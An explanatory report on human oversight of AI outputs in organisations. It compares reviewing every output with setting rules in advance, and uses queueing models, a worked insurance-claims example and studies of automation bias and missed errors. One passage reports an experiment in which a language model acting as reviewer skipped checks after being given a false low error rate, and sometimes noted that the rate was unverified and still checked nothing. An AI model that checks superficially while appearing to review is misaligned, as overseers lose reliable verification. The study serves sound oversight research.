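# Reviewing every AI output or setting the rules beforehand: human oversight in organisations and the limits of reviewer capacity

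## The two designs and what they ask of people

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means monitoring an AI system, judging what it produces and intervening when it goes wrong. Insurers, hospitals, banks and public agencies use AI to draft letters, score applications and propose decisions, and each must decide where in that process a person should exercise judgement. One common approach is human-in-the-loop review, in which no AI output takes effect until a person has examined and approved it. Another is human-before-the-loop design, in which, before the system produces any output, people set its scope, criteria and limits, the tests it must pass and the rules for handing a case to a person. Human-on-the-loop monitoring falls between the two, with the system acting by default while a person watches and can intervene.

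All of these depend on reviewer capacity, meaning the time, attention, expertise, information and authority that people have for judging outputs. They need it at different times and from different people, which is easiest to see by following a single decision.

### One claim under each design

In a hypothetical insurance claims office, with invented figures, AI software drafts 1,200 decisions a day. Of these, 60 contain a material error, such as one that changes whether a customer gets paid or how much. Five reviewers each have six usable hours a day, and checking a draft properly takes six minutes. One customer claims for water damage after a pipe bursts. The software wrongly drafts a refusal citing the policy's exclusion for slow leaks, even though the plumber's report in the file describes a sudden burst.

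Under human-in-the-loop review, the draft goes into a queue, and a reviewer decides on this particular claim before the letter goes to the customer. She reads the plumber's report, compares it with the exclusion and replaces the refusal with a payment. If she skips the report and clicks "approve", the refusal becomes an escaped error, which is a faulty output that passes review and takes effect.

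Under human-before-the-loop design, people made the main decisions months earlier. A claims manager, a senior adjuster and a lawyer agreed that the software may pay water-damage claims up to a set sum by itself, and that it may never refuse a claim because of an exclusion. Each of these is a standing rule, a decision that people make once and that applies to every later case of its kind. The software therefore cannot send the refusal, and the claim goes to an adjuster. This is called escalation, which means that a person gets a case because it meets a condition people set in advance. The adjuster reads the file much as the reviewer would have, but she sees the day's other drafts only if they also meet a condition.

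Suppose instead that the software is right to draft a payment but subtracts the customer's excess (the part of a loss that the customer bears) twice. A reviewer will notice only if they are paying attention and check the sum. Under standing rules, if the people who wrote them did not foresee this fault, the letter goes out within seconds, and the office finds out when the customer complains or somebody samples past payments.

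Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that organisations can rely so heavily on foresight. They write about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps without instructions for each one. They argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions such a system might take, and that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs more than most organisations can afford, so people have to assess the agent while it runs. The objection is stronger for systems with more freedom. Software that writes one kind of letter from one kind of file can do fewer unexpected things than an agent with access to the office's bank account. Mitchell and her co-authors also say that real-time supervision is not safe by default, since having an overseer present does not make the oversight reliable.

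### Where the terms come from

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than current AI. Engineers have built flight simulators with a human in the loop since the 1960s to train pilots in emergency procedures, according to IEEE's *Human In The Loop*. Mitchell and colleagues trace today's usage to three traditions. The human prevents harm in aviation, authorises consequential actions in the debate over autonomous weapons, and provides material for further training in machine learning. A claims reviewer may well do all three when she stops a bad refusal, authorises a payment and makes a correction that the software's vendor can train on. An organisation that promises "a human in the loop" hasn't said which of these jobs it means.

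In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) also call the standard definition misleading and set out the many roles a human in the loop might play. They want policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of just adding a person.

The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy first fitted to a ship in 1980, is an old example of people exercising judgement in advance. In its automatic mode, it can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile with no human input, because a missile skimming the sea leaves two or three seconds to react. People decide when to switch the gun on and set the limits within which it operates. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, uses the gun to argue that the phrase on its own specifies almost nothing. He prefers the approach of the US Department of Defense, whose directive on autonomous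 weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with the appropriate level depending on context.

"Human before the loop" is a much newer term, and its meaning isn't settled. In a 2025 article for the software company SAS, Josh Beck presents it as an improvement on human-in-the-loop. He uses it fairly narrowly, to mean that a developer judges a system's fitness before deployment by testing it in a realistic environment outside production. If the system can't do the task, nobody has to risk using it on real data. The same article describes a "dynamic" stop, which pauses the system for a person only when a case meets certain criteria. This report calls this escalation, but Beck classes it as human-in-the-loop. Saxton places the person "before" the loop in a different sense, as someone who shapes the training data and corrects the model before anyone switches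 it on.

Neighbouring terms overlap with it, including "human-in-command", which comes from the European Union's expert group on AI. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) reports that the term covers the ability to oversee a system's overall activity and to decide on its use. The group's "on the loop" also includes intervention during the design cycle. Companies use "in command" in opposite ways. For the AI firm Omdena, it means that oversight happens through boundaries. For the business-software firm Workday, it means that a person makes the final call, with the AI's output as only one input. A claims office that adopted Omdena's meaning could have almost nobody look at individual claims, while one that adopted Workday's could have somebody decide every claim.

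In this report, human-before-the-loop design means that people set the scope, criteria, limits, tests and escalation rules for a particular use of AI before the system produces any outputs. Beck's fitness test is one part of this. Labelling data to train a general model is not, because the labellers don't decide what a given organisation will let the system do.

### Gates and switches

"In", "on" and "before" the loop describe a person's position, which can be vague. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces these positions with a causal test of what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person's role is constitutive, and the paper classes the arrangement as human-in-the-loop. If a decision results anyway but the person could have prevented or changed it, her role is corrective, and the paper classes the arrangement as human-on-the-loop.

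Suppose all five reviewers in the invented claims office catch flu at once. If the office uses human-in-the-loop review, 1,200 drafts pile up and no customer gets an answer. If it instead sends every letter at five o'clock unless somebody pulls it, the letters still go out, including the 60 with errors. The reviewers' screens could look identical in both cases. Baum and Laux make the same point about a well-known scale of automation published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. On the scale, this is just one more step, but Baum and Laux think it gives the person a different kind of causal role.

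Corrective work can happen at three times in their account:

- Synchronous: a person watches the system run and can change an output before it takes effect.
- Asynchronous: a person reads logs or audits results afterwards, and can change only how the system behaves in future.
- Anticipatory: a person sets constraints and limits of authority before the system operates.

Anticipatory oversight is the closest scholarly match to human-before-the-loop design. Every design choice constrains what a system later does, so Baum and Laux count only choices that target a live decision process, fit a specific deployment and, most importantly, can be revised after people see how the system behaves. The claims office's ban on automatic refusals meets these conditions, since the manager can read last month's outcomes and amend it. Beck's test before release probably wouldn't meet them by itself, so human-before-the-loop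 design as defined here is a little wider than anticipatory oversight.

They also point out that anticipatory oversight acts on the process and never on a single decision, so it can't help a customer whose excess the software has subtracted twice. One office can still combine the roles, because the classification depends on the decision in question. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but brakes by itself in an emergency, at thresholds that a person can adjust beforehand. In the claims office, people set the rules for routine payments in advance and must approve each refusal.

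Baum and Laux argue that a gate may supply no oversight at all. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce the AI's risks substantially. A person can be a gate without meeting this definition. If the invented office's drafts are divided evenly, each reviewer gets 240 a day. A reviewer who approves all 240 unread has no effect on what the letters say, even though every letter needs her approval.

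Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always a corrective role. On this view, a reviewer who reads files carefully has two roles, because she is part of the process and also checks it from outside. The radiologist in Gaube, Langer and colleagues' *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) has both roles. The radiologist uses a diagnostic system, notices a wrong output, judges it a risk to the patient, overrides it and reports the pattern to others, who can restrict the system's use. Baum and Laux argue that combining the roles creates conflicts of interest and a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or comparing the reviewer's judgements with independent benchmarks.

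One can accept Baum and Laux's concern about empty approval gates without adopting their terms. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), counts any active human monitoring and evaluation with the ability to intervene as oversight, whether the person is a gate or a switch. Baum and Laux argue from definitions and offer no data, so their paper can't show how many approval gates are empty in practice. Under either definition, a log full of approvals is weak evidence of oversight.

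### Nominal review and the parts of reviewer capacity

Nominal review is review that an organisation records but that could not have changed the outcome. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", meaning arrangements where the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. A real review can still fail, as when a reviewer reads the plumber's report and misunderstands it, but she could have caught the error, and better training might help her next time.

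Approval rates don't distinguish careful review from no review very well. In the invented office, a perfect reviewing team would approve 1,140 of the 1,200 drafts unchanged, or 95%, and a team that read nothing would approve 100%. Better software would narrow the gap further. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a high rate of unchanged approvals may reflect either a strong model or ceremonial review, and they want organisations to test directly whether reviewers have the power to change outcomes.

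That power has several parts, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. Time is the easiest to measure. In the invented example, checking all 1,200 drafts properly would take four times the hours that the five reviewers have. Reviewers also need attention, since a reviewer can have her full six minutes for a draft and not concentrate on it. She needs expertise to tell a burst pipe from a slow leak from a written description, and she needs information, which here means seeing the plumber's report as well as the software's summary of the file.

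Organisations most easily take a reviewer's authority for granted. The EDPS observes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Its example of missing authority is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise grades in 2020. The algorithm left about 40% of students with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, a problem that more time or expertise would not have fixed.

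Other lists use different categories. Kasneci and Kasneci include incentives, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) includes what motivates overseers to exercise their role. Motivation matters (a reviewer whose bonus depends on closed files has a reason to review them less carefully), but it may be better to treat it as a factor in whether people use the capacity they have. The table shows what each design needs in the claims office.

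| Part of capacity | Human-in-the-loop review | Human-before-the-loop design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Minutes per draft, all day, from every reviewer | A long block before launch and at each revision, from the rule-writers; minutes per escalated case, from adjusters |
| Attention | Steady across hundreds of similar drafts, from every reviewer | Concentrated while writing and testing rules, from the rule-writers; case by case after escalation, from adjusters |
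| Expertise | Enough to judge the case at hand, from every reviewer | Enough to foresee kinds of case and kinds of failure, from a few senior people; enough to judge hard cases, from adjusters |
| Information | The full file at the moment of review, for every reviewer | Past cases and test results before launch, then data on outcomes, for the rule-writers; the full file, for adjusters |
| Authority | To change or reject a draft before it takes effect, for every reviewer | To restrict or stop the software before and after launch, for managers; to decide escalated cases, for adjusters |

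The work described in the middle column of the table takes a lot of staff time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper that draws its lessons from policing, argues that this defeats the purpose of the software. With a narrow tool, a person only has to judge whether an output makes sense in a wider context. General-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself, so checking it properly requires the same time, attention and expertise that the organisation hoped to free up. The paper concludes that an organisation cannot coherently promise both the full benefits of automation and full human judgement over the same work.

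That seems right where checking a piece of work means redoing it, but too strong where checking takes much less time. If an adjuster in the invented office needed 40 minutes to write a decision and six to check one, the office could review every draft and still save most of the labour, provided it employed enough reviewers.

The design in the right-hand column moves much of the demand to fewer and more senior people, and it is less clear how well they can meet it. Faas and colleagues expect specifying constraints to be more varied than repetitive monitoring, but they also expect that people doing it will find it harder to see what their interventions achieve. They note that nobody has yet studied anticipatory oversight empirically.

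## How much reviewer time it takes to check everything

An organisation that wants a person to check every output can work out roughly how much reviewer time it needs before it deploys anything. The load is the number of outputs multiplied by the minutes that a proper check takes, and reviewers can carry it only if

outputs per day × minutes per check ≤ reviewers × usable minutes per reviewer.

In the invented claims office, the software drafts 1,200 decisions a day and a proper check takes six minutes, so checking them all takes 7,200 minutes. Each reviewer has six usable hours a day, or 360 minutes, so the office needs 20 reviewers. It has five, who together have 1,800 minutes, or 1.5 minutes per decision.

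The minutes per check are easy to underestimate. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the same condition as V × L ≤ C (volume times load per item must not exceed capacity) and divides the load per item into three kinds of work. A reviewer has to work out what kind of statement she is reading, since a fact needs a different check from an opinion or a calculation, then judge it, and then act on her judgement. A manager who times only the reading will leave out the time spent on corrections. If each correction in the invented office took 15 minutes, reviewers who found 57 of the 60 errors would need another 855 minutes a day, which is the work of more than two extra people.

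### Why reviewers need idle time

Twenty reviewers would be enough if a full day's drafts were waiting each morning and every check took exactly six minutes. When drafts arrive through the day, reviewers sometimes run out of work and at other times fall behind, and they can't use their idle time to check drafts that haven't arrived yet. Drafts therefore wait longer as the team gets closer to being busy all the time.

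According to queueing theory, when drafts arrive at random and review times vary, the average wait grows in proportion to u/(1−u), where u is utilisation, the share of reviewers' available time that the work takes up. If a single reviewer takes six minutes per review on average, a draft waits an average of 6 × u/(1−u) minutes before she starts on it. The wait is 24 minutes at 80% utilisation and 114 minutes at 95%. At 100%, waits keep getting longer for as long as the office runs that way.

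The waits of 24 and 114 minutes assume that review times vary considerably, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) takes the general formula from the 1930s work of Pollaczek and Khinchine. It multiplies the wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. The waits above correspond to c = 1. If every review took exactly six minutes, c would be zero and the waits would halve to 12 and 57 minutes. If a few exceptionally long reviews raised c² to 3, the waits would double to 48 and 228 minutes. Bursts of arrivals, such as claims after a storm, lengthen waits in much the same way.

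Sharing a queue shortens waits a lot. When five reviewers take drafts from one line, the average wait is about 3 minutes at 80% utilisation but still rises to 21 minutes at 95%. The invented office would need 25 reviewers to run at 80%. Its five reviewers can properly review 300 drafts a day, so 900 join the backlog every day. By the end of a five-day week, 4,500 drafts are waiting, and the team would need another 15 working days to clear them even if no new ones came in.

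### What a shorter check catches

An office in this position will probably shorten its checks. The damage depends on how the catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that reviewers detect, rises with time. Suppose that it follows the curve

catch rate = 1 − exp(−t/2),

where t is minutes spent on a draft. Reviewers then find half of whatever errors remain in every 1.4 minutes of checking. Six minutes catches 95% of errors and 1.5 minutes catches 53%. The curve is an assumption to reason with, and measured catch rates depend on much besides time.

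Returns under this curve fall quickly. In the invented office, spending one minute on each of the 1,200 drafts catches about 24 of the 60 errors. Extending every check from five minutes to six takes another 1,200 minutes and catches about two more errors, which is around ten hours of review per error.

This makes a brief check of every draft look surprisingly effective. If the five reviewers spread their 1,800 minutes evenly across all the drafts, they catch about 32 errors. If they instead spend the full six minutes on each of 300 randomly chosen drafts, they catch about 14, because roughly 45 of the errors are in drafts that nobody opens.

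The comparison changes if a reviewer needs time to understand a case before she can find anything. Suppose she spends the first minute on each case opening the file and reading what the customer is claiming for. A 1.5-minute review then leaves only half a minute for checking, while a six-minute review leaves five. The table uses the invented figures for the office, with 1,800 minutes of review in every row.

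| Drafts checked | Minutes per draft | Errors caught with no orientation time | Errors caught with one minute of orientation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,200 | 1.5 | 32 | 13 |
| A random 600 | 3 | 23 | 19 |
| A random 300 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

With orientation time included, the thin check and the full check perform nearly equally well, and checking half the drafts for three minutes each does better than both. An office choosing among these options would need to know its own orientation time, which it can measure with a stopwatch. It could do better than picking drafts at random if reviewers had some idea which ones were riskier.

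### When it pays to leave drafts unread

Errors that reviewers miss often come back as complaints and corrections, and Bartolucci and Vivo include this in their queueing model. An AI tool drafts a task with almost no human time, a person reviews the draft, and some of the errors she misses return to the same team as extra work. However fast the tool drafts, it relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus expected repair time is less than the time needed to do the task by hand.

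A quick check can fail badly on this measure. If each missed error in the invented office later took a total of two hours of the same five reviewers' time, the 28 errors that get past a 1.5-minute check would create about 3,400 minutes of work a day, nearly twice the time the team has.

Customers may also wait longer even when AI saves time on average. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later needs repair, which raises the average to 51 minutes. Each long repair delays the tasks queued behind it. If tasks arrive at half the rate the manual team can handle, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The wait is shorter with AI only when tasks arrive at more than about 76% of the rate the manual team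 can handle.

The model also covers a reviewer who can guess, from a quick look, how likely a draft is to be wrong. Every minute that she spends on one draft delays the rest, so a minute of review costs more when the queue is long. She minimises the cost of that delay plus the expected cost of the errors she lets through. The solution is a cut-off:

cut-off probability of error = cost of a minute of review ÷ (catching speed × cost of an escaped error).

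The reviewer should leave a draft unread if its chance of being wrong is below the cut-off. Suppose an escaped error does as much harm as losing 600 minutes of staff time, and the catching speed is 0.5 per minute, as on the assumed curve. If a minute of review uses up only that minute, the cut-off is 0.33%, and she should look at almost everything. If the queue is long enough that a minute of review causes delay and effort equivalent to 20 minutes of staff time, the cut-off rises to 6.7%. The average draft in the invented office has a 5% chance of being wrong, so she should then approve it without reading it. Each such approval would be nominal review, even though she made a sensible decision about her time.

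The reviewer may check least when risky drafts are most common. Risky drafts take longer to review and create more repair work, so a run of them lengthens the queue and makes each minute of the reviewer's time more valuable. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two calculations that differ only in how common risky drafts are, and find that the cut-off for review rises from about 11% to 33% when there are more of them.

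The model is theoretical, and nobody has fitted it to workplace data. It also assumes a fixed number of reviewers, so what is rational for the reviewer may be a poor choice for her employer, who could hire more people or send less work to the software. The result also depends on who measures the harm from a missed error. If a customer accepts a wrong refusal, the insurer records no repair work, so leaving drafts unread seems less harmful than it is.

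### Better software and wrong error rates

Better software may not reduce the rate at which errors get past reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking with the same kind of exponential curve, which comes from the US Navy's search theory of the 1940s. In this model, a reviewer knows the error rate and checks each draft for as long as it is worth her time. As the software improves, she spends less time on each draft, and errors get past her at the same rate as before. Accuracy improves only once errors are so rare that checking is no longer worth her time.

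In the invented office, 60 drafts a day are wrong, and six-minute checks let about three errors through. If six minutes is the right length and better software cuts the 60 wrong drafts to six, the right length falls to about 1.4 minutes, which five reviewers can manage for every draft. The better software would solve the staffing problem, but about three errors a day would still escape, so the letters would be no more accurate. This assumes that reviewers spot errors just as readily when there are very few to find, which is doubtful, and that they know the error rate.

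Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer works from the wrong error rate, using language models as the reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Some briefs contained a seeded error, a fault planted on purpose to measure the catch rate. The model could look up lines in the companies' accounts one at a time, and a full check took nine lookups. Its instructions were to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

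In the main comparison, 30% of drafts were wrong. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When they gave the rate as 3%, the model made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and a wrong figure got through in nine of the 40. Using the stated times for lookups and errors, the reduced checking saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of trouble per brief later.

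Across the whole comparison, the model failed to correct the wrong figure only in reviews where it had not opened a line that exposed it. Lijo also added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

In this experiment, one model followed a price list while checking for planted errors, and Lijo says the results show nothing directly about people. A human reviewer is rarely given a price for a missed error, and she may skip a check because she is tired or bored. The experiment is more directly relevant to organisations that use one AI to check another. It also slightly supports the assumed shape of the catch curve, at least for this model. The model caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, though the exponential curve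 fitted only slightly better than a straight line.

Measuring the true error rate also takes reviewer time. Lijo calculates that an organisation must fully check about 300 drafts and find no errors before it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its drafts are wrong. At six minutes each, these checks would take all five reviewers in the invented office a whole day.

### Whether review uses up the time saved

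*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, the policing paper, claims that an organisation cannot have both full automation and full human judgement over the same work. The reason is that to find an error in an AI-written analysis, a reviewer must either already know the right analysis or work it out herself. If she already knows it, the AI's contribution was redundant, and if she has to work it out, she is doing the job the AI was supposed to do for her.

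The first half of the dilemma seems weak. An adjuster may see at once that a claim is payable and still be glad she doesn't have to write the letter. The second half fails for anything she can check without redoing it, such as a figure she can compare with the accounts or a quoted policy clause she can look up.

GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI on tasks from a range of occupations, gives a rough idea of how long review takes in professional work. Lijo reports that experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it. So if an expert reviews everything, even an instant and flawless AI could make the work at most 3.7 times faster. For GPT-5, Lijo estimates a speedup of 1.1 to 3.6 times, depending on how much work it takes to fix a failed draft. OpenAI's announcement said frontier models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts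 only the model's own time.

The 109 minutes is the time spent grading attempts, and a careful reviewer on the job may need more or less. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss nothing. Still, a weaker version of the policing paper's claim holds. Reviewing everything can eliminate most of the promised saving, but not necessarily all of it.

For some tasks, such as summarising, checking the output properly can take almost as long as doing the work without AI. A reviewer can check each sentence of a summary against the file fairly quickly, but she has to read the whole file to find out what the summary leaves out. The policing paper observes that every element of an AI's analysis can be correct and the whole can still mislead, and Naito notes that a summary containing only statements from its source can reverse the source's meaning by omission. A police analyst who properly reviews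 a summary of several hundred pages of witness statements may save almost no time. Six minutes is enough in the invented office because its files are short.

A quick check can also test the wrong thing. The policing paper cites a 2025 study by Rein in which AI models often wrote code that passed its automated tests but was still unfit for use.

People who do this work describe a similar shift from producing to checking. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, draw on an industry panel they held for business students in New Zealand. By their account, the person who created a document used to do about 80% of the work, but now does less than 20% and leaves the rest to the reviewer. Somebody with an AI tool can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject they know little about, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Tate and Yang add that reviewers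 sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up.

This is testimony, and Tate and Yang report no measurements behind these figures. The percentages also don't establish that reviewers have more to do. If a report once took 100 hours and now takes 25, then 20% of the old total and 80% of the new one are both 20 hours. Reviewers have more to do only if checking each document takes longer or if colleagues produce more documents, and Tate and Yang describe a substantial rise in volume. Bartolucci and Vivo's rational reviewer would let things go under pressure, but so would an exhausted one, and an anecdote isn't enough to distinguish the two. Records of code review in software teams are better evidence of how people behave as volume rises.

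### When the volume keeps growing

Hiring more reviewers can fix a load that is too large, but it works poorly when the load grows by some percentage every year. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Adding the same number of reviewers every year helps for longer, but the load eventually outgrows them. Capacity keeps up permanently only if it grows by at least the same percentage as the load.

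Naito writes about institutions where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month's figures don't establish a trend, and Naito acknowledges having no direct estimate of how fast the load is growing.

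There is better evidence that cutting the time per item does harm. Naito cites a 2017 study by Frakes and Wasserman of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they got for each application. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Naito's model is theoretical, and he has not calibrated it on any institution's records.

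He proposes limiting what enters the queue. An institution would cap its reviewers' total weekly hours and limit how many submissions each verified person can make. It would also score submissions by features that a computer can count, such as pages and references. Submissions over the limits could still get in, but the submitter would have to give up some time, for instance by waiting several hours at an office that checks identity. Nobody would judge content at this stage, because that would take either the reviewers' time or another fallible AI.

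Naito simulates the plan with assumed ranges for growth, staffing and evasion. Combining submission limits with scoring delays overload from year five to year eight, a median gain of three years over adding reviewers alone. This advantage mostly disappears if submitters learn to game the score within about six years, and Naito thinks that with AI help they might need only one or two. The limit on submissions per person is more robust than the scoring.

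Another problem, which Naito acknowledges, is that waiting in an office is much harder for people who are disabled or live far away. He offers the plan only as proof that some mechanism could meet his requirements. Even milder limits can face legal challenges. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule restricting how many claims an applicant could make as of right, and it dropped the rule in 2009 after a court challenge.

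The argument fits an insurer less well than a patent office, because Naito excludes organisations whose volume depends on a caseload they control, and an insurer's claims depend largely on how many policies it has sold. The invented office could cap its software at the 300 drafts a day that five people can check properly, but the other 900 customers would still need an answer. Writing those decisions by hand, at 40 minutes each, would take 100 more people. A cap would at least make the shortage visible, since managers are likely to notice 900 unanswered claims a day sooner than 28 wrong letters.

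## Why reviewers miss errors

More time helps only if a reviewer uses it to find errors and then acts on what she finds. She may suspect that a refusal is mistaken and approve it anyway. Or she may look carefully and find nothing, because her screen doesn't show the plumber's report. In signal detection theory, these are separate problems. The first concerns her readiness to reject outputs, and the second concerns her ability to tell good outputs from bad.

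### Ability and readiness

Suppose a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every draft and rejects any draft that raises it above a threshold. Faulty drafts look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the levels of suspicion overlap because some faulty drafts read smoothly and some sound ones look odd.

Her ability to discriminate, which researchers write as d′ ("d-prime"), is the gap between the average suspicion that faulty and sound drafts give her, measured in standard deviations. Her readiness to reject depends on where she puts the threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of draft, then

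d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The false alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer rejects. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

The table applies this to the invented claims office, where 60 of the day's 1,200 drafts are faulty and 1,140 are sound. In this example, the office has enough reviewers to read every draft. The rates are also invented.

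| Reviewing team | d′ | Sound drafts rejected | Faulty drafts caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2.1 | 114 (10%) | 48 (80%) |
| Same ability, less ready to reject | 2.1 | 23 (2%) | 32 (53%) |
| Less ability, same false alarm rate | 1.0 | 114 (10%) | 23 (39%) |

A manager who counts only the errors caught will see two teams that got worse. The second team can see the faults but lets doubtful drafts through, perhaps because reviewers have to justify every rejection. If the manager drops that requirement, the team may catch 48 errors again. The third team needs better information or training, because if it simply rejected more drafts, it would have to send back about 500 sound ones a day to catch 48 faulty ones.

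Being slow to reject isn't always a mistake. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of her errors should reject a draft when

likelihood ratio > (sound drafts ÷ faulty drafts) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of an escaped error).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a reviewer is to see the evidence in a faulty draft than in a sound one. The invented office has 19 sound drafts for each faulty one, so if passing a faulty draft and rejecting a sound one are equally bad, the ratio must be at least 19 to justify rejection. If better software cut the faulty drafts to 1%, it would have to be at least 99. A reviewer who treats the two mistakes as equally bad therefore has good reason to reject less as errors become rarer. But if missing an error is much worse than an unnecessary second look, she should reject on weaker evidence.

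### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this with an artificial baggage-screening task, varying how often the images contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and signs of disease in mammograms. Professionals are also susceptible, according to studies of trained radiologists and US airport screeners cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

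Rarity seems to reduce both reviewers' readiness to report an error and their ability to discriminate errors from correct work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes the effect in some circumstances to a habit of responding "absent", which makes people answer too quickly. People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, so many of the targets they miss are ones they never looked at. Even a reviewer with good judgement can't discriminate using evidence she hasn't looked at. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, eye-tracking studies of radiologists trace more than a third of missed cancers to an incomplete search.

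Mind wandering may explain much of why reviewers miss errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only change to improve detection was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. This also raised false alarms, as one would expect if people had become more willing to say "present" without getting better at telling whether a target was there. Forcing people to slow down did not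 help, so an office that sets a minimum time per draft may not catch more errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* later found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones, although prevalence still influenced performance more than reward did.

None of these experiments involved reading prose, so how far they apply to a claims reviewer is partly guesswork. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image, unlike the fleeting signals in older vigilance experiments, stays in view until the expert moves on. A draft letter does too, so the reviewer can also stop looking too soon. But a baggage screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, whereas a refusal letter can read perfectly well and still be wrong because it doesn't match another document. A reviewer could read every word of the letter and miss the error.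 It's plausible that reviewers miss a larger share of errors in text as errors become rarer, but there is no good reason to expect the same 30%.

Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses a task closer to the reading people do in offices. It combines a formal model with a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters were hired to review 44 résumés. Dell'Acqua argues that better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so a high-performing system can lead to worse joint results than a weaker one. This explanation is based on incentives rather than the lapses of attention in the search experiments, but both predict that people will check less carefully as the software improves.

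### Following the AI's answer

Reviewers of AI drafts are also susceptible to automation bias because, unlike the participants in the search experiments, they always see a machine's answer.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a trial in which 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing each recommendation, which showed how well they did without help.

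The physicians' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, so they must sometimes have overruled it when it was right. In the other three blocks they caught much of the bad advice and did better than the AI, but their answers were still less accurate than those given without AI advice.

In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians, who were correct 58% of the time, agreed with wrong advice the other 42%. Some of these errors weren't automation bias, since physicians also make mistakes unaided. But unaided accuracy didn't fall significantly from block to block, so tiredness and harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline. Rarity can't explain it either, because half of the recordings in every block were abnormal and the AI's errors became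 very common. Apparently the physicians could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal recordings but lacked the readiness to overrule the AI.

Few of them noticed that the system had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it unprompted afterwards, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. This is worrying for an organisation that relies on its reviewers to report a failing system.

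In the trial, the AI got steadily worse from block to block over only 40 recordings, while a real fault might be subtler or come and go. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the bad advice.

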